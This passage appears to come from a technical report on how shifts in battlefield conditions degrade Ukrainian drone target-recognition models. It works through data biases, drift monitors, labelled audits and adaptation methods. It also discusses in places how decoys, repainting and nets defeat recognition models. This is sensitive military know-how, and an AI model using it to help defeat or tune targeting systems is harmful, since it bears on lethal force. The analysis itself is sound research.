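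Label shift can occur when drones move to a different area. The strikes behind the front are on roads that military and civilian vehicles share, so more of a model's flags will probably be wrong there than at the front. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at the Military Academy of Belgium, told RFE/RL that military models must stay narrow for this reason, so one trained on military buses should not also pick out school buses. But a model that accepts only close matches to known military vehicles is easier to defeat with new paint. The arrival of a new type of drone is also label shift.

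Decoys can count as label shift or concept shift. If developers treat "decoy" as a separate class, that class's share rises, which is label shift. If the model has only the classes "tank" and "no tank", an image that looks like a tank is less likely to show a real one than before, which is concept shift.

Changes in enemy habits also cause concept shift. An interceptor pilot near Kostiantynivka told the Kyiv Independent (*Winter has grounded Ukraine's interceptor drones, gutting Kyiv's air defense*) that Russian reconnaissance drones used to circle one place for an hour or two but now fly a single loop and leave. Software that had learned to identify reconnaissance by long circling would miss these short visits. Forecasting tools have a similar weakness. *Ukraine-NATO AI built to forecast Russia's front-line drone attacks* (Vivdych, 2026) describes a model that predicts attacks from past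 data and weather. Its developers tested it on real data, but if Russian commanders change when or where they attack, a forecast based on last month's pattern could send air-defence crews to the wrong place.

### How Ukraine collects and shares its data

More than 9,000 Ukrainian drones are in the air, recording many terabytes of footage a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026). Much of the useful video passes through DELTA, a battle-management system that shows friendly and enemy positions on a live map, where recognition software called Avengers scans it. In 2024, Avengers detected 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence statement *Kateryna Chernohorenko*. It now processes more than 100,000 drone streams a month, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*.

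Avengers Labs, a related platform, lets companies train their own models on this material. It holds 5 million annotated frames of tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and drones. The frames came from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to the ministry's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*. About 30 Ukrainian companies use the platform and 12 British ones are due to join, according to UNIAN's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ*, a summary of a New York Times report. UNIAN writes of 5 million videos, but the ministry's figure is 5 million frames, which is far less material. Companies use the platform for free, but they must license the software they develop to the Ukrainian army.

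Brave1 Dataroom, a separate service, opened in January 2026. Brave1, Ukraine's defence innovation cluster, runs it on Palantir software, and it was first meant to help developers detect and intercept Shahed-type attack drones, according to Digital State's *Ukraine launches Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir to train AI models*. The ministry says in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* that more than 100 Ukrainian companies have access and that the images cover different weather, times of day and sensors.

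Ukraine has much more video than labelled data. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) gives a total of more than two million hours of footage. Samuel Bendett, who studies the Russian military, told International Policy Digest that Ukraine announced that total in December 2024, so the archive has probably grown since. At 25 frames a second, two million hours contain 180 billion frames, or about 36,000 for each annotated one. Labelling every frame would be unnecessary, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. Still, a developer for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", told Euromaidan Press that labelled and cleaned data were in shorter supply than raw video. He also said that label quality matters far more than model quality.

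### What the performance figures mean

The ministry says its software detects 70 per cent of all enemy targets in real time, by day and by night. It doesn't explain how it measured this or give separate figures for snow or fog. Nobody can count every enemy target on a battlefield, so the testers probably counted only those that people had found in the video. An earlier statement on Digital State, a government website, gave the same 70 per cent for vehicles and equipment alone. Adding infantry, who are smaller, would normally change the rate, so the ministry may have reused an old figure.

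Sellers' claims need more caution. The head of a company that trained a combat model on Avengers Labs claimed an error rate below 5 per cent. UNIAN uses the same term for false detections and missed targets, so it is unclear which he meant. The figure also comes from training, not combat. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, attributes his system's effectiveness partly to training on "millions" of videos. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that the American company Enabled Intelligence plans to train models on 500,000 hours of Ukrainian drone footage. Neither number measures how well a model recognises a vehicle whose appearance has changed since the footage was recorded.

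### How fast each side adapts

The ministry says it continuously adds to its training data, but it has not said how often it retrains its models. Published figures for the pace of change at the front are rough. Drone designs evolve every six weeks, according to C-UAS Hub's *UK and Ukraine strike three-year drone technology pact*, while CEPA's *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* puts the innovation cycle at months, or sometimes weeks.

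In the timing rule, six weeks gives T = 42 days. For the update time, L, the nearest published figure is American: the 18th Airborne Corps's normal cycle of development, testing and feedback took 90 days, as Probasco reported. The share of time out of date is then

min(1, 90/42) = 1

A model on that cycle would always be out of date. If the changes came at random instead of at regular intervals, it would be out of date 88 per cent of the time. For the model to be out of date only a quarter of the time with regular changes, an army would need an update time of about ten days.

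The two figures come from different armies, and a redesigned drone may have a new radio but look the same from outside. If only every third redesign changed the drone's appearance, T would be 126 days and the share would fall to 71 per cent.

Secrecy can slow updates for outside companies. Ukraine anonymises the data and releases them on a delay to protect soldiers who are still fighting, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. The length of the delay is not public, but if it were two weeks, a company's model would be out of date for a third of each six-week cycle, even if labelling, training and testing took no time.

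### Video that never comes back

A drone records only what it flies over, and developers can use the video only if it reaches them. Drones fly less in cold, fog and low cloud, so there is probably less footage from those conditions. Air defences shoot drones down and jammers cut their links, so the most heavily defended and jammed areas are likely to supply the least video.

The gap matters most for drones that have to rely on their own recognition software. Models trained on Avengers data can steer a drone through the last stage of an attack or let it search an area on its own. If the link fails and the drone is destroyed, nobody learns what the model detected or whether it missed a target.

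Suppose half of 1,000 flights face heavy jamming. Video comes back from 450 of the 500 quiet flights but only 50 of the jammed ones, so jammed flights make up 10 per cent of the training data. Each flight passes the same number of vehicles, and the model finds 80 per cent of them on quiet flights and 40 per cent on jammed ones. A test on the returned video would show a detection rate of 76 per cent, although the real average is 60 per cent. The next model learns from the same mix, so it will probably miss vehicles in the same conditions, and most of those misses won't come back on video either.

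### Vehicles that nobody noticed

Labels are also biased, because people can label only what they notice. The vehicles they overlook still appear in the training frames, and training programs normally treat anything unlabeled as background. An overlooked vehicle under a net therefore trains the model to treat similar shapes as background.

A month's video might contain 1,000 vehicles, 300 of them under nets. If labellers notice 90 per cent of those in the open and 30 per cent of those under nets, they label 630 and 90, or 720 in all. A model trained on these labels might then find 90 per cent of the labelled vehicles in the open, half of the labelled ones under nets, and none of the unlabelled ones, for a total of 612. If the test labels have the same gaps, the detection rate will appear to be 85 per cent (612 of 720), but the true rate is 61 per cent (612 of 1,000). The ministry's 70 per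 cent could contain this kind of error.

The test also penalises a better model for finding any of the 280 unlabelled vehicles, because it counts each one as a false report. Developers who try to reduce false reports may therefore make the model worse at finding vehicles under nets.

Labellers could reduce this bias by examining a random sample of frames in which neither the software nor an operator reported anything. When a hidden vehicle reveals its position, for example by firing, they could also go back and label it in earlier video. To replace footage lost to jamming, the army could fly drones over its own vehicles, jam the drones' link and recover the recordings afterwards. Outside companies would struggle to check the labels. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* explains that these companies send their code to Avengers Labs and don't handle the footage directly.

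### Whether a large flow of data is enough

Deborah Fairlamb, who invests in Ukrainian defence technology, told Euromaidan Press that constant updating gives Ukraine its advantage. Western developers also use satellite images, terrain footage and mock-up targets. Fairlamb has a financial interest in this claim, but her reasoning holds for most covariate shift. Old pictures of green lorries are still valid training data after the Russians paint some lorries in stripes. Developers can add pictures of striped lorries without discarding the old ones, and the updated model would still recognise the lorries if the Russians went back to green paint.

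A common disguise also provides many training images. Suppose people spot 120 painted vehicles a week, equal to 1 per cent of the equipment that Avengers detected weekly in 2024. With 30 usable frames of each vehicle, they would have 3,600 images a week. That is within the "thousands" that Humphreys mentions, though the images would show only 120 vehicles. Five rare missile launchers would yield only 150 images, so new data helps least with scarce equipment. It also helps more when labellers can still recognise a vehicle under its paint than when a net hides the vehicle from both labellers and models.

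The objection that an adapting enemy makes old data misleading is strongest for concept shift. From old video in which a single pass meant a harmless flight, or every tank shape was a real tank, a model now learns the wrong answer. A large archive can make this worse. If developers add 5,000 corrected frames to 5 million old ones, the new frames make up about 0.1 per cent of the total, so a model can get every one of them wrong and lose only about 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy. Developers can give recent frames more weight or delete old ones, but first they have to know which answers have changed.

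Developers could measure how quickly Ukraine's data age by training one model on frames up to the end of June and another on frames up to the end of September, then testing both on carefully labelled video from October. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* made a similar comparison for malware, and the older detectors did much worse. No such result for Avengers is public. If the June model did nearly as well as the September one, even on rare and disguised vehicles, the size of the archive would matter more than its age, and the objection would be much weaker.

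### Armies that are not at war

Most countries have no comparable footage of a modern war, The Decoder notes in *Four years of war, millions of hours of drone footage*. Britain became the first foreign country to secure access to Avengers Labs, through an agreement the UK government announced on 24 August 2026 in *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. A defence source told Janes that Britain was considering using the data for "decision support and target identification functions" (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*).

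The ground vehicles in those frames are mostly Russian, filmed by Ukrainian drones in Ukrainian landscapes. The frames should be more useful for a war with Russia in eastern Europe than for one in a desert or at sea. Even in eastern Europe, British drones may carry different cameras or fly at different heights, which would be another covariate shift.

One British pilot project uses Ukrainian data far from where they were collected. It turns buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor that will protect a defence site in Britain from protesters and hostile intelligence gathering. Footsteps may shake a cable in much the same way in both countries, but far more of the people near a British base will be harmless, so a larger share of the alarms would probably be false.

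Access to Ukraine's data may not last, either. *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes the data as strategic leverage for Kyiv, which could in principle restrict access. An army that buys a fixed archive avoids that risk, but its data start to age as soon as the seller stops adding to them.

Ukraine's practice of updating models should transfer to other armies better than its data. An opponent has good reason to hide new disguises in peacetime, so an army may have no examples of them when a war begins. It could prepare by having one team change the appearance of the army's own vehicles without warning, while another team has to notice the change, collect and label images, and get a corrected model to users. The exercise would measure how long an update takes and which step is slowest, but not how quickly a real enemy would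 respond. The army would also have to repeat it for different tasks. "Jack", another National Guard developer, told Euromaidan Press that tracking with a thermal camera at night and with an ordinary camera by day each need their own training and evaluation.

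## Detecting shift without labels: tests on aerial images

Drift monitors can shorten the update time because most of them need only the incoming images and the model's own outputs, not checked labels.

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested monitors of this kind from three open-source software packages. They first trained three classifiers on RESISC45, a collection of aerial photographs sorted by type of scene. They then gave the classifiers the same types of scene from two independent collections, AID and UCMerced, which cover different places and come from different sensors. Every classifier lost accuracy:

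| Classifier | RESISC45, then AID | RESISC45, then UCMerced |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.5%, then 88.2% | 98.2%, then 84.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 97.7%, then 91.0% | 98.4%, then 88.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 97.9%, then 93.3% | 98.8%, then 91.5% |

These classifiers label whole images rather than search them for vehicles, so their accuracy is a poor guide to target recognition. The monitors are easier to apply to that task because they compare numbers computed from the images, whatever the images contain. But the new collections differ from the old one in several ways, so the results can't show how a monitor would respond to snow alone.

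### Scoring one image at a time

The simplest monitor gives each image x a score s(x), which is high when the image suits the model and low when it looks unfamiliar. Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024), in *Combine and Conquer*, write the rule as a threshold γ:

flag x if s(x) ≤ γ

Developers can choose γ from the scores of familiar images. If 5 per cent of these score below γ, the monitor will wrongly flag about 500 of every 10,000 familiar images.

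A monitor that uses the obvious score, the model's highest softmax confidence, can miss a strange image. In the earlier softmax example, a familiar image and a strange one both had a confidence of 91 per cent. Their highest raw scores were 5 and 1 respectively, so a monitor using the highest raw score with a threshold of 3 would separate them.

Using the model's highest raw score instead of its highest confidence made almost no difference in practice. Almansour and Tonguz measured how often the monitor rated a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as less familiar than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect monitor 1. With ResNet-18 and the UCMerced images, the confidence method reached 0.724 and the raw-score method 0.726. The best of six methods, which measures how far the network's internal numbers for an image lie from those of the training classes, reached only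 0.773. At a threshold that handled 95 per cent of one group correctly, the six methods got 83 to 88 per cent of the other group wrong.

These methods took only 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, though a drone's own computer would probably be slower. A unit could use them to pick out odd images for an analyst. But one odd image is poor evidence that conditions have changed, because it may just show a rare event under the old conditions. Dadalto and colleagues therefore consider single-image scoring unsuited to detecting distribution shift, which requires a group of images.

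### Comparing a batch with a reference set

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the scores of a new batch with the scores of a stored reference set. Let F_old(z) be the share of reference images that score z or less, and F_new(z) the same share for the new batch. The test finds the largest gap between them:

D = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

Suppose 20 per cent of the reference images have a confidence of 70 per cent or less, and 50 per cent of the new images do. If the gap is no larger at any other confidence level, D is 0.30. The threshold for an alarm depends on the number of images. With 1,000 reference images and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, D must exceed about 0.34 for a batch of 16 new images, 0.24 for a batch of 32 and 0.18 for a batch of 64. A gap of 0.30 would therefore trigger an alarm with 32 new images but not with 16.

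Almansour and Tonguz ran eight batch detectors on groups of 16, 32 and 64 images. Detection improved as the groups grew, but by very different amounts for different detectors. The Cramér-von Mises test, which adds up the gaps along the whole curve instead of taking the largest, detected most shifted groups of 16. The Hellinger distance, which compares the shapes of two histograms, missed most of them. The ranking also varied with the classifier and the image collection, so a developer can't simply adopt the top-ranked detector. They scored each detector by the share of shifted groups that triggered an alarm, so one that raised an alarm for every group would score 100 per cent.

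The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test ran faster in the software package Alibi-Detect than in NannyML. These timings exclude the time needed to collect the images, which could be much longer. If a drone passes a new scene once a minute, a batch of 64 images takes more than an hour to fill. Taking 64 frames from a few seconds of video would be quicker, but the frames would be nearly identical, and the test would treat them as 64 separate pieces of evidence.

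A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test handles one number per image. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many at once, using a similarity function that gives 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = average similarity among old images + average similarity among new images − 2 × average similarity between old and new

If the average similarity between images is 0.8 within each group and 0.5 across the two groups, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6. With no shift, the similarity across groups would also be about 0.8, and the result would be about 0. To test whether 0.6 could be due to chance, the software shuffles the images between the two groups many times and counts how often the result is at least as large.

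Another approach is to train a second classifier to tell old images from new ones. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) train it on half of each group and test it on the rest. If nothing has changed, it should do no better than chance. On 100 test images, half of them new, chance alone would give 61 or more correct answers less than 2 per cent of the time, so a score of 61 suggests a shift. The method also picks out the images most typical of the new conditions, which an analyst can inspect for a likely cause, such as snow.

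The old-versus-new classifier needs a lot of data to work well. Rabanser and colleagues simulated many shifts in pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects. With 100 new images, the classifier detected 21 per cent of the shifts, while Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the original model's confidence scores detected 47 per cent. With 10,000 images, the figures were 67 and 79 per cent.

Small or partial changes were much harder to detect. When a shift affected every image, the best method detected it 64 per cent of the time from 100 images. When it affected one image in ten, the detection rate was 25 per cent from 100 images and 54 per cent from 1,000. Fog over a whole valley should therefore trigger a monitor much sooner than new paint on a tenth of the lorries, even if the model can almost never find the repainted lorries.

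### Watching a stream

A unit that runs a batch test every day will eventually get a false alarm. If each test has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days without any change is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 per cent. Sequential tests limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole period.

Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, built one for robots that repeat the same task. After each run, the software takes one image from that run and one from a stored set of older images, and a small neural network guesses which is newer. Without a shift the guess is right half the time. If S_n is the number of right guesses after n runs, the software computes

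M_n = e^(S_n) / ((1 + e) / 2)^n

M starts at 1. Each right guess multiplies it by about 1.46 and each wrong guess by about 0.54. Without a shift, right and wrong guesses are equally likely, so M stays the same on average, which makes it a martingale. The chance that it ever reaches a value C is then at most 1/C, so an alarm at M = 100 limits the chance of a false alarm to 1 per cent, however long the monitor runs.

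M passes 100 after 13 correct guesses in a row. If the network is right 90 per cent of the time, an alarm comes after about 16 runs, and if it is right 70 per cent of the time, after about 58. Below 62 per cent, M tends to shrink, so a weak shift may never cause an alarm. Luo and colleagues retrain the network after every run, which should improve its guesses as new images build up.

They tested the method in a flight simulator with an aircraft that steered along a runway by camera. As daylight faded, the alarm came after 14 evening runs on average. An older martingale method took 161 and missed the change in 34 of 100 trials. When they tilted the camera, the alarm took about 22 runs. In 300 trials with no change, the alarm sounded twice. They also had a small robot steer towards a docking target, which they covered a little more after each run. The alarm came at run 21, and the robot first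 failed at run 30.

Those nine runs of warning depended on the damage being gradual. A Russian unit can repaint its lorries overnight, and the model would then miss targets during the dozen or more flights the monitor needed to respond. The guarantee also depends on using separate runs, because images from one flight resemble each other. Luo and colleagues suggest pooling data from many robots working at the same time. A drone force could pool data quickly, but only from drones whose links still work.

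### Alarms about harmless change

All these tests detect differences between two sets of images, but many differences do no harm. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on images of objects taken from one side, then tested it on images of the same objects taken from the other side. Their tests correctly reported a shift, but the classifier was as accurate as before. A monitor might have given the same alarm for Simpson's missile model, which did fail after a change of viewing angle.

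The more images a test compares, the smaller the change that sets off an alarm. With 10,000 old images and 10,000 new ones, a gap of only 2 percentage points is enough for a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to raise one. A unit that collects data from many drones could get an alarm every day just because the sun was a little lower. Officers who receive constant alarms may learn to dismiss them, as commanders reportedly dismissed the alerts on old target records before the Minab strike.

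Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, reduced such alarms by adjusting the monitor to mild changes in the inputs. When they brightened some of the pictures in a standard image set, a conventional martingale test raised an alarm at the mildest level, while theirs raised one at the fifth level but not at the first or third. But their monitor needs the right answer for each new example, which an army often doesn't have.

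*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes a monitor for tables of data that needs no labels. It raises an alarm only if the inputs have changed and the model's confidence suggests that accuracy has fallen. Adding the confidence condition raised the average share of harmless shifts that caused no alarm from 50 to 83 per cent. It didn't help on one set of bank records, where the model's confidence fell sharply although the change was harmless. If a model is overconfident, its high confidence would suppress a genuine alarm, so Simpson's model might never have triggered this monitor.

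In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should judge a monitor by how many of the model's errors it catches, because an unfamiliar input may be harmless and the model can still fail on a familiar one. By that standard, the detection rates in the aerial study are only a first step, since they measure how often shifted groups of images are detected, not how many errors are caught.

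### When the images stay the same

A monitor that uses only the images cannot detect concept shift in the strict sense. In the earlier example of the captured tanks, the images stay the same, so the model's outputs do too. The monitor raises an alarm exactly as often as it would without the shift, and collecting more images doesn't help.

Prinster and colleagues detect this kind of change by running two tests side by side, one that uses only the inputs and one that also uses the right answers. If only the second test raises an alarm, the link between input and answer has probably changed. To run the second test in the tank example, someone would have to find out who was driving the tanks.

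Some methods try to estimate accuracy directly from unlabelled data. The best evidence on overhead images comes from *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025). Its software computes 12 signals for each image, such as the highest confidence and the gap between the two highest raw scores. It learns from labelled examples how these signals relate to right and wrong answers, then estimates the chance that each new answer is right. A statistical test compares the average estimate for the new images with the average for the old ones. Accuracy had fallen by more than 3 percentage points in about 8,400 of almost 29,000 trials on satellite images of land use, and the software did not approve the new images in any of those 8,400.

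This is much more useful than an ordinary drift alarm because it estimates the model's accuracy, rather than only detecting that the images have changed. But the estimate depends on the signals relating to accuracy in the same way under the new conditions. If a model is right on 90 per cent of old images and 25 per cent of new ones, and its signals barely change, the software will estimate about 90 per cent for both and approve the new images. Pouget and colleagues can give no guarantee for such a case. They also exclude label shift and assume that nobody is trying to deceive the system, which is false when an enemy uses decoys.

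*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) instead looks for alternative models that disagree strongly with the one in use. It proves that this method can detect harmful change, but again only under assumptions about the shift and the true labels. No amount of unlabelled data can confirm those assumptions. Pouget and colleagues recommend that developers regularly collect a small labelled set from the new conditions and use it to correct the estimate.

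### An audit with labels

If a unit must collect labels anyway, it can measure the model's errors directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines harmful shift as a rise in a model's average error above the level its developers accepted. For a target recognition model, the natural measure is the detection rate.

Suppose the rate was 80 per cent when the army approved the model. An analyst takes a random sample of objects that were really present and counts how many the model reported. The audit should have at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the rate is still 80 per cent, and an 80 per cent chance of an alarm if it has fallen to p₁. With p₀ for the old rate, the number of objects needed is about

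n = [1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

For a fall from 80 to 60 per cent, this is (1.645 × 0.40 + 0.842 × 0.49)² / 0.20², or about 29. The rule for the analyst is simple: raise an alarm if the model missed ten or more of the 29. Smaller falls take far more checks:

| Detection rate falls from 80% to | Objects to check | Time at ten a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13 | 2 days |
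| 60% | 29 | 3 days |
| 70% | 109 | 11 days |
| 75% | about 420 | 6 weeks |

Detecting a fall in accuracy half as large takes roughly four times as many checks. If a unit makes enough checks each day to detect a serious failure in three days, it would take six weeks to detect a loss of five points at the same rate. If the enemy changes its equipment every six weeks, as some drone makers in Ukraine do, the audit would finish just as the next change arrived. An audit should therefore catch large failures quickly, but the unit may have to tolerate small ones or find more analysts.

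An alarm also doesn't identify the type of shift. The 29 objects would show a fall in detection whether the cause was snow, nets or a new vehicle that the model had no label for. To find the cause, someone would have to look at the missed objects together. A test of detection alone would also overlook the problem with the captured tanks, because the model still finds them but labels them as hostile. To catch that error, the analyst would have to check each object's label as well.

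Repeating the audit every three days lets false alarms accumulate, but a sequential test can limit them here too. The choice of test affects how long it takes to detect a shift. When Prinster and colleagues simulated a concept shift in medical spending records, their method needed about 116 labelled examples to detect it, while a method that tracked errors directly under a comparable limit on false alarms needed 537. At ten labels a day, detection would take about 12 days with the first method and 54 with the second.

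### Objects the system never reported

The calculation assumes a random sample of all the objects present, which is the hardest part to arrange. The easiest images to check are those in which the model reported something, because they are already on an analyst's screen. But an audit that checks only the model's reports can reveal false ones, while leaving out every object the model missed. It would therefore give a detection rate of 100 per cent, whether the true rate was 80 or 30.

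The audit must therefore include images in which the system detected nothing. The time this takes depends on how rare the objects are. If one frame in 50 contains a tank, an analyst would have to review about 1,450 random frames to find 29 tanks, which takes four hours at ten seconds a frame. Finding 420 tanks would take 21,000 frames and about 58 hours.

Checking a larger share of the flagged frames than of the unflagged ones reduces the work of estimating a model's detection rate, as long as the analyst corrects for the difference. Suppose a day's video yields 10,000 frames, and 200 of them contain one tank each. The model finds 120 of the tanks and also flags 380 empty frames. An analyst checks 100 of the 500 flagged frames and 950 of the other 9,500, and finds 24 tanks in the first group and 8 in the second, as expected on average. Because the analyst checked one flagged frame in five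 and one unflagged frame in ten, the 24 tanks represent 120 and the 8 represent 80, which gives the true detection rate of 60 per cent. Without this correction, the estimate would be 24 out of 32, or 75 per cent.

That estimate depends heavily on the eight missed tanks. The sample would contain four or fewer missed tanks by chance about 9 per cent of the time, and with four the estimate would be 75 per cent. An analyst who overlooked half of the eight would get the same wrong answer, which is quite likely if nets hide the tanks from people as well as from the model. Flights over an army's own vehicles in recorded positions would avoid that error, but only for disguises the army has thought of.

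Drift monitors can reduce the labelling an audit needs by showing where to look first. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the images that the old-versus-new classifier is most certain are new, and checking the original model on those. In their experiments, this meant labelling only 0.1% to 1% of the images. The check can give early warning of a failure, but it can't replace the measured detection rate because it covers only the strangest images. An army would also need to audit some images chosen at random, because after a pure concept shift the images that need new answers look no stranger than the rest.

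## Adapting a model without new labels: tests on later satellite images

Unlabelled images can reveal that conditions have changed, and some methods also use them to adapt the model to the new conditions. These methods would suit an army that has far more video than it can label. In a long-running public test of the idea, researchers train models on satellite images of ordinary buildings and land from earlier years, then evaluate them on images from later years.

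### Earlier years and later years

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets that shift in realistic ways. One of them, FMoW (Functional Map of the World), asks a model to sort satellite images into 62 types of building or land use. The 76,863 training images date from 2002 to 2013, and the main test images from 2016 to 2018. A separate test set comes from the training years. Both test sets show places that are absent from the training images, so a model can't do well just by remembering a site. With ordinary training, accuracy was as follows:

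| Region | Images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All regions | 59.7% | 53.0% |
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% |

The overall fall was about 7 points, but the fall in Africa was 37 points. Results in parts of a continent may also be worse than the continental figure. *OT on the Map* (2026) divides the same collection by country because conditions vary so much within continents.

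A shortage of African training images doesn't fully explain the fall, because Oceania had even fewer and its accuracy fell less. Koh and colleagues suggest that Africa may have changed more over the period. They also checked whether a new satellite sensor introduced in 2014 had caused a sudden drop, but accuracy declined gradually, to 48.1 per cent on images from 2017.

The later images could simply have been harder to classify. To test this, the researchers replaced half of the training images with labelled ones from 2013 to 2018, keeping the total the same. Overall accuracy on the later images rose from 53.0 to 57.4 per cent, and accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.3 to 48.6 per cent, so the recent labels recovered much of the lost accuracy. Accuracy on the older images fell by less than one percentage point.

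### What the unlabelled images added

In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added 173,208 unlabelled images from the later period and tried six ways of using them. The table gives accuracy in the worst region.

| Method | How it uses the later images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Ignores them | 34.8% |
| CORAL | Matches the averages and spread of the network's internal numbers for old and new images | 34.1% |
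| DANN | Discourages internal numbers that reveal whether an image is old or new | 34.6% |
| Pseudo-Label | Trains on the model's own guesses, updated with every batch | 33.7% |
| FixMatch | Does the same, but also asks for the same answer on heavily altered copies | 32.1% |
| SwAV | Learns general image features from them before training on the old labels | 36.3% |
| Noisy Student | Has a fully trained model label them, then trains another model on the results | 37.8% |
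| Training with true labels | Uses the correct answer for each later image | 58.7% |

Only two of the six methods beat ordinary training. The better one, Noisy Student, gained 3 points, about an eighth of what training on true labels gained (about 24 points).

FixMatch and Noisy Student both use a model's own guesses as training labels, but FixMatch starts using them before the model has learned much and keeps changing them. Sagawa and colleagues suspect this constant updating does harm.

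The results were worse on a task closer to target recognition, finding heads of wheat in overhead photographs of fields. None of the methods the researchers tried on it beat ordinary training, and Pseudo-Label lowered the score from 50.5 to 42.7. The researchers also used labelled images from conditions outside the training data to choose each method's settings, and a unit facing a sudden change might not have such images.

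### Larger pretrained models

These experiments are several years old, and larger models have since done better. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) used CLIP, a model pretrained on a large collection of images and captions. Without further training, CLIP scored 18.7 per cent in the worst region on the later FMoW images. After ordinary training on the old labelled images, it scored 40.2 per cent, more than Noisy Student achieved using later images.

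The best result, 42.8 per cent, came from limiting how far training could change the network's internal numbers. A simple penalty on large changes did as well as Morelli and colleagues' more elaborate method. The same models scored 69.2 per cent on images from the training years, but that is an average over all regions, so time accounts for only part of the difference between the two figures.

A newer image model than the version of CLIP they used might do better on FMoW. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a gain of 13 points over its predecessor on ObjectNet, a difficult set of photographs of everyday objects, though results on ground-level photographs are weak evidence for performance on satellite images. The 42.8 per cent is far below the 58.7 per cent that a smaller network reached with true labels.

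### Correcting for changed class proportions

If only the class proportions have changed, a developer can correct the model's answers without retraining it. Suppose half the vehicles in the training data were military, but only 5 per cent of vehicles are military on the road where the model now operates. If the model gives a vehicle a 0.8 probability of being military, the corrected probability is about 0.17.

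The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability of "military" divided by the probability of "civilian". The model's odds are 0.8/0.2, or 4. The training data had odds of 0.5/0.5, or 1, and the road has odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. So

corrected odds = 4 × 0.053 / 1 = 0.21

corrected probability = 0.21 / (1 + 0.21) = 0.17

With more than two classes, one multiplies each class's probability by its new share divided by its old share, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The method assumes that P(X|Y) has stayed the same, that is, that military and civilian vehicles each look as they did before.

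The correction doesn't change how the vehicles rank, so an analyst with time to check only the top 50 would check the same 50. But on this road, a vehicle needs an original score of 0.95 to get a corrected score of 0.5, which means an even chance of being military. An operator who keeps a threshold of 0.5 after the correction will therefore get fewer false reports but miss more military vehicles. If missing one could do serious harm, the operator should lower the threshold.

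The new proportion is usually unknown, but one can estimate it from the number of flags. Let d be the share of military vehicles that the model flags, f the share of civilian vehicles it flags by mistake, and q the share of all vehicles it flags on the new road. Then the military share π satisfies

q = dπ + f(1 − π), so π = (q − f) / (d − f)

In the earlier example, d was 90 per cent and f was 5 per cent. If that model flags 925 of 10,000 vehicles in new, unlabelled images, π is (0.0925 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 5 per cent.

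Another way is to start with the old proportion as a guess, use it to correct every score, take the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeat. With the same model and a first guess of 50 per cent, the next guesses are 17, 9, 7 and 6 per cent, and they settle at 5. This works only if the original scores were calibrated on the old data.

Either method gives a poor estimate from a small sample. With 100 vehicles, the estimate could easily be anywhere from zero to 12 per cent. If the model flagged fewer than five of them, the formula would give a negative share.

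Snow or nets cause a more serious error because they break the assumption. If they cut the true detection rate from 90 to 45 per cent, the model flags only 7 per cent of vehicles on the same road. The formula still uses 90 per cent, so it estimates a military share of 2.4 per cent instead of 5. The correction then lowers the vehicle's probability from 0.8 to 0.09 instead of 0.17. The model was already missing military vehicles, and the correction makes it miss more.

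FMoW shows how hard it is to know when the correction applies. Class proportions in Africa differ greatly from those elsewhere, with fewer recreational facilities and more single homes, and Koh and colleagues think this may explain part of the fall in accuracy. But the model did well on African images from the training years, so a regional difference in proportions can't explain the whole fall. Across the full dataset, they found no similarly large change in proportions between the early and late periods.

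### Reweighting the training images

To correct for covariate shift, developers can retrain the model on the old images and give more weight to those that resemble the new ones. The weight is the ratio of the two densities:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

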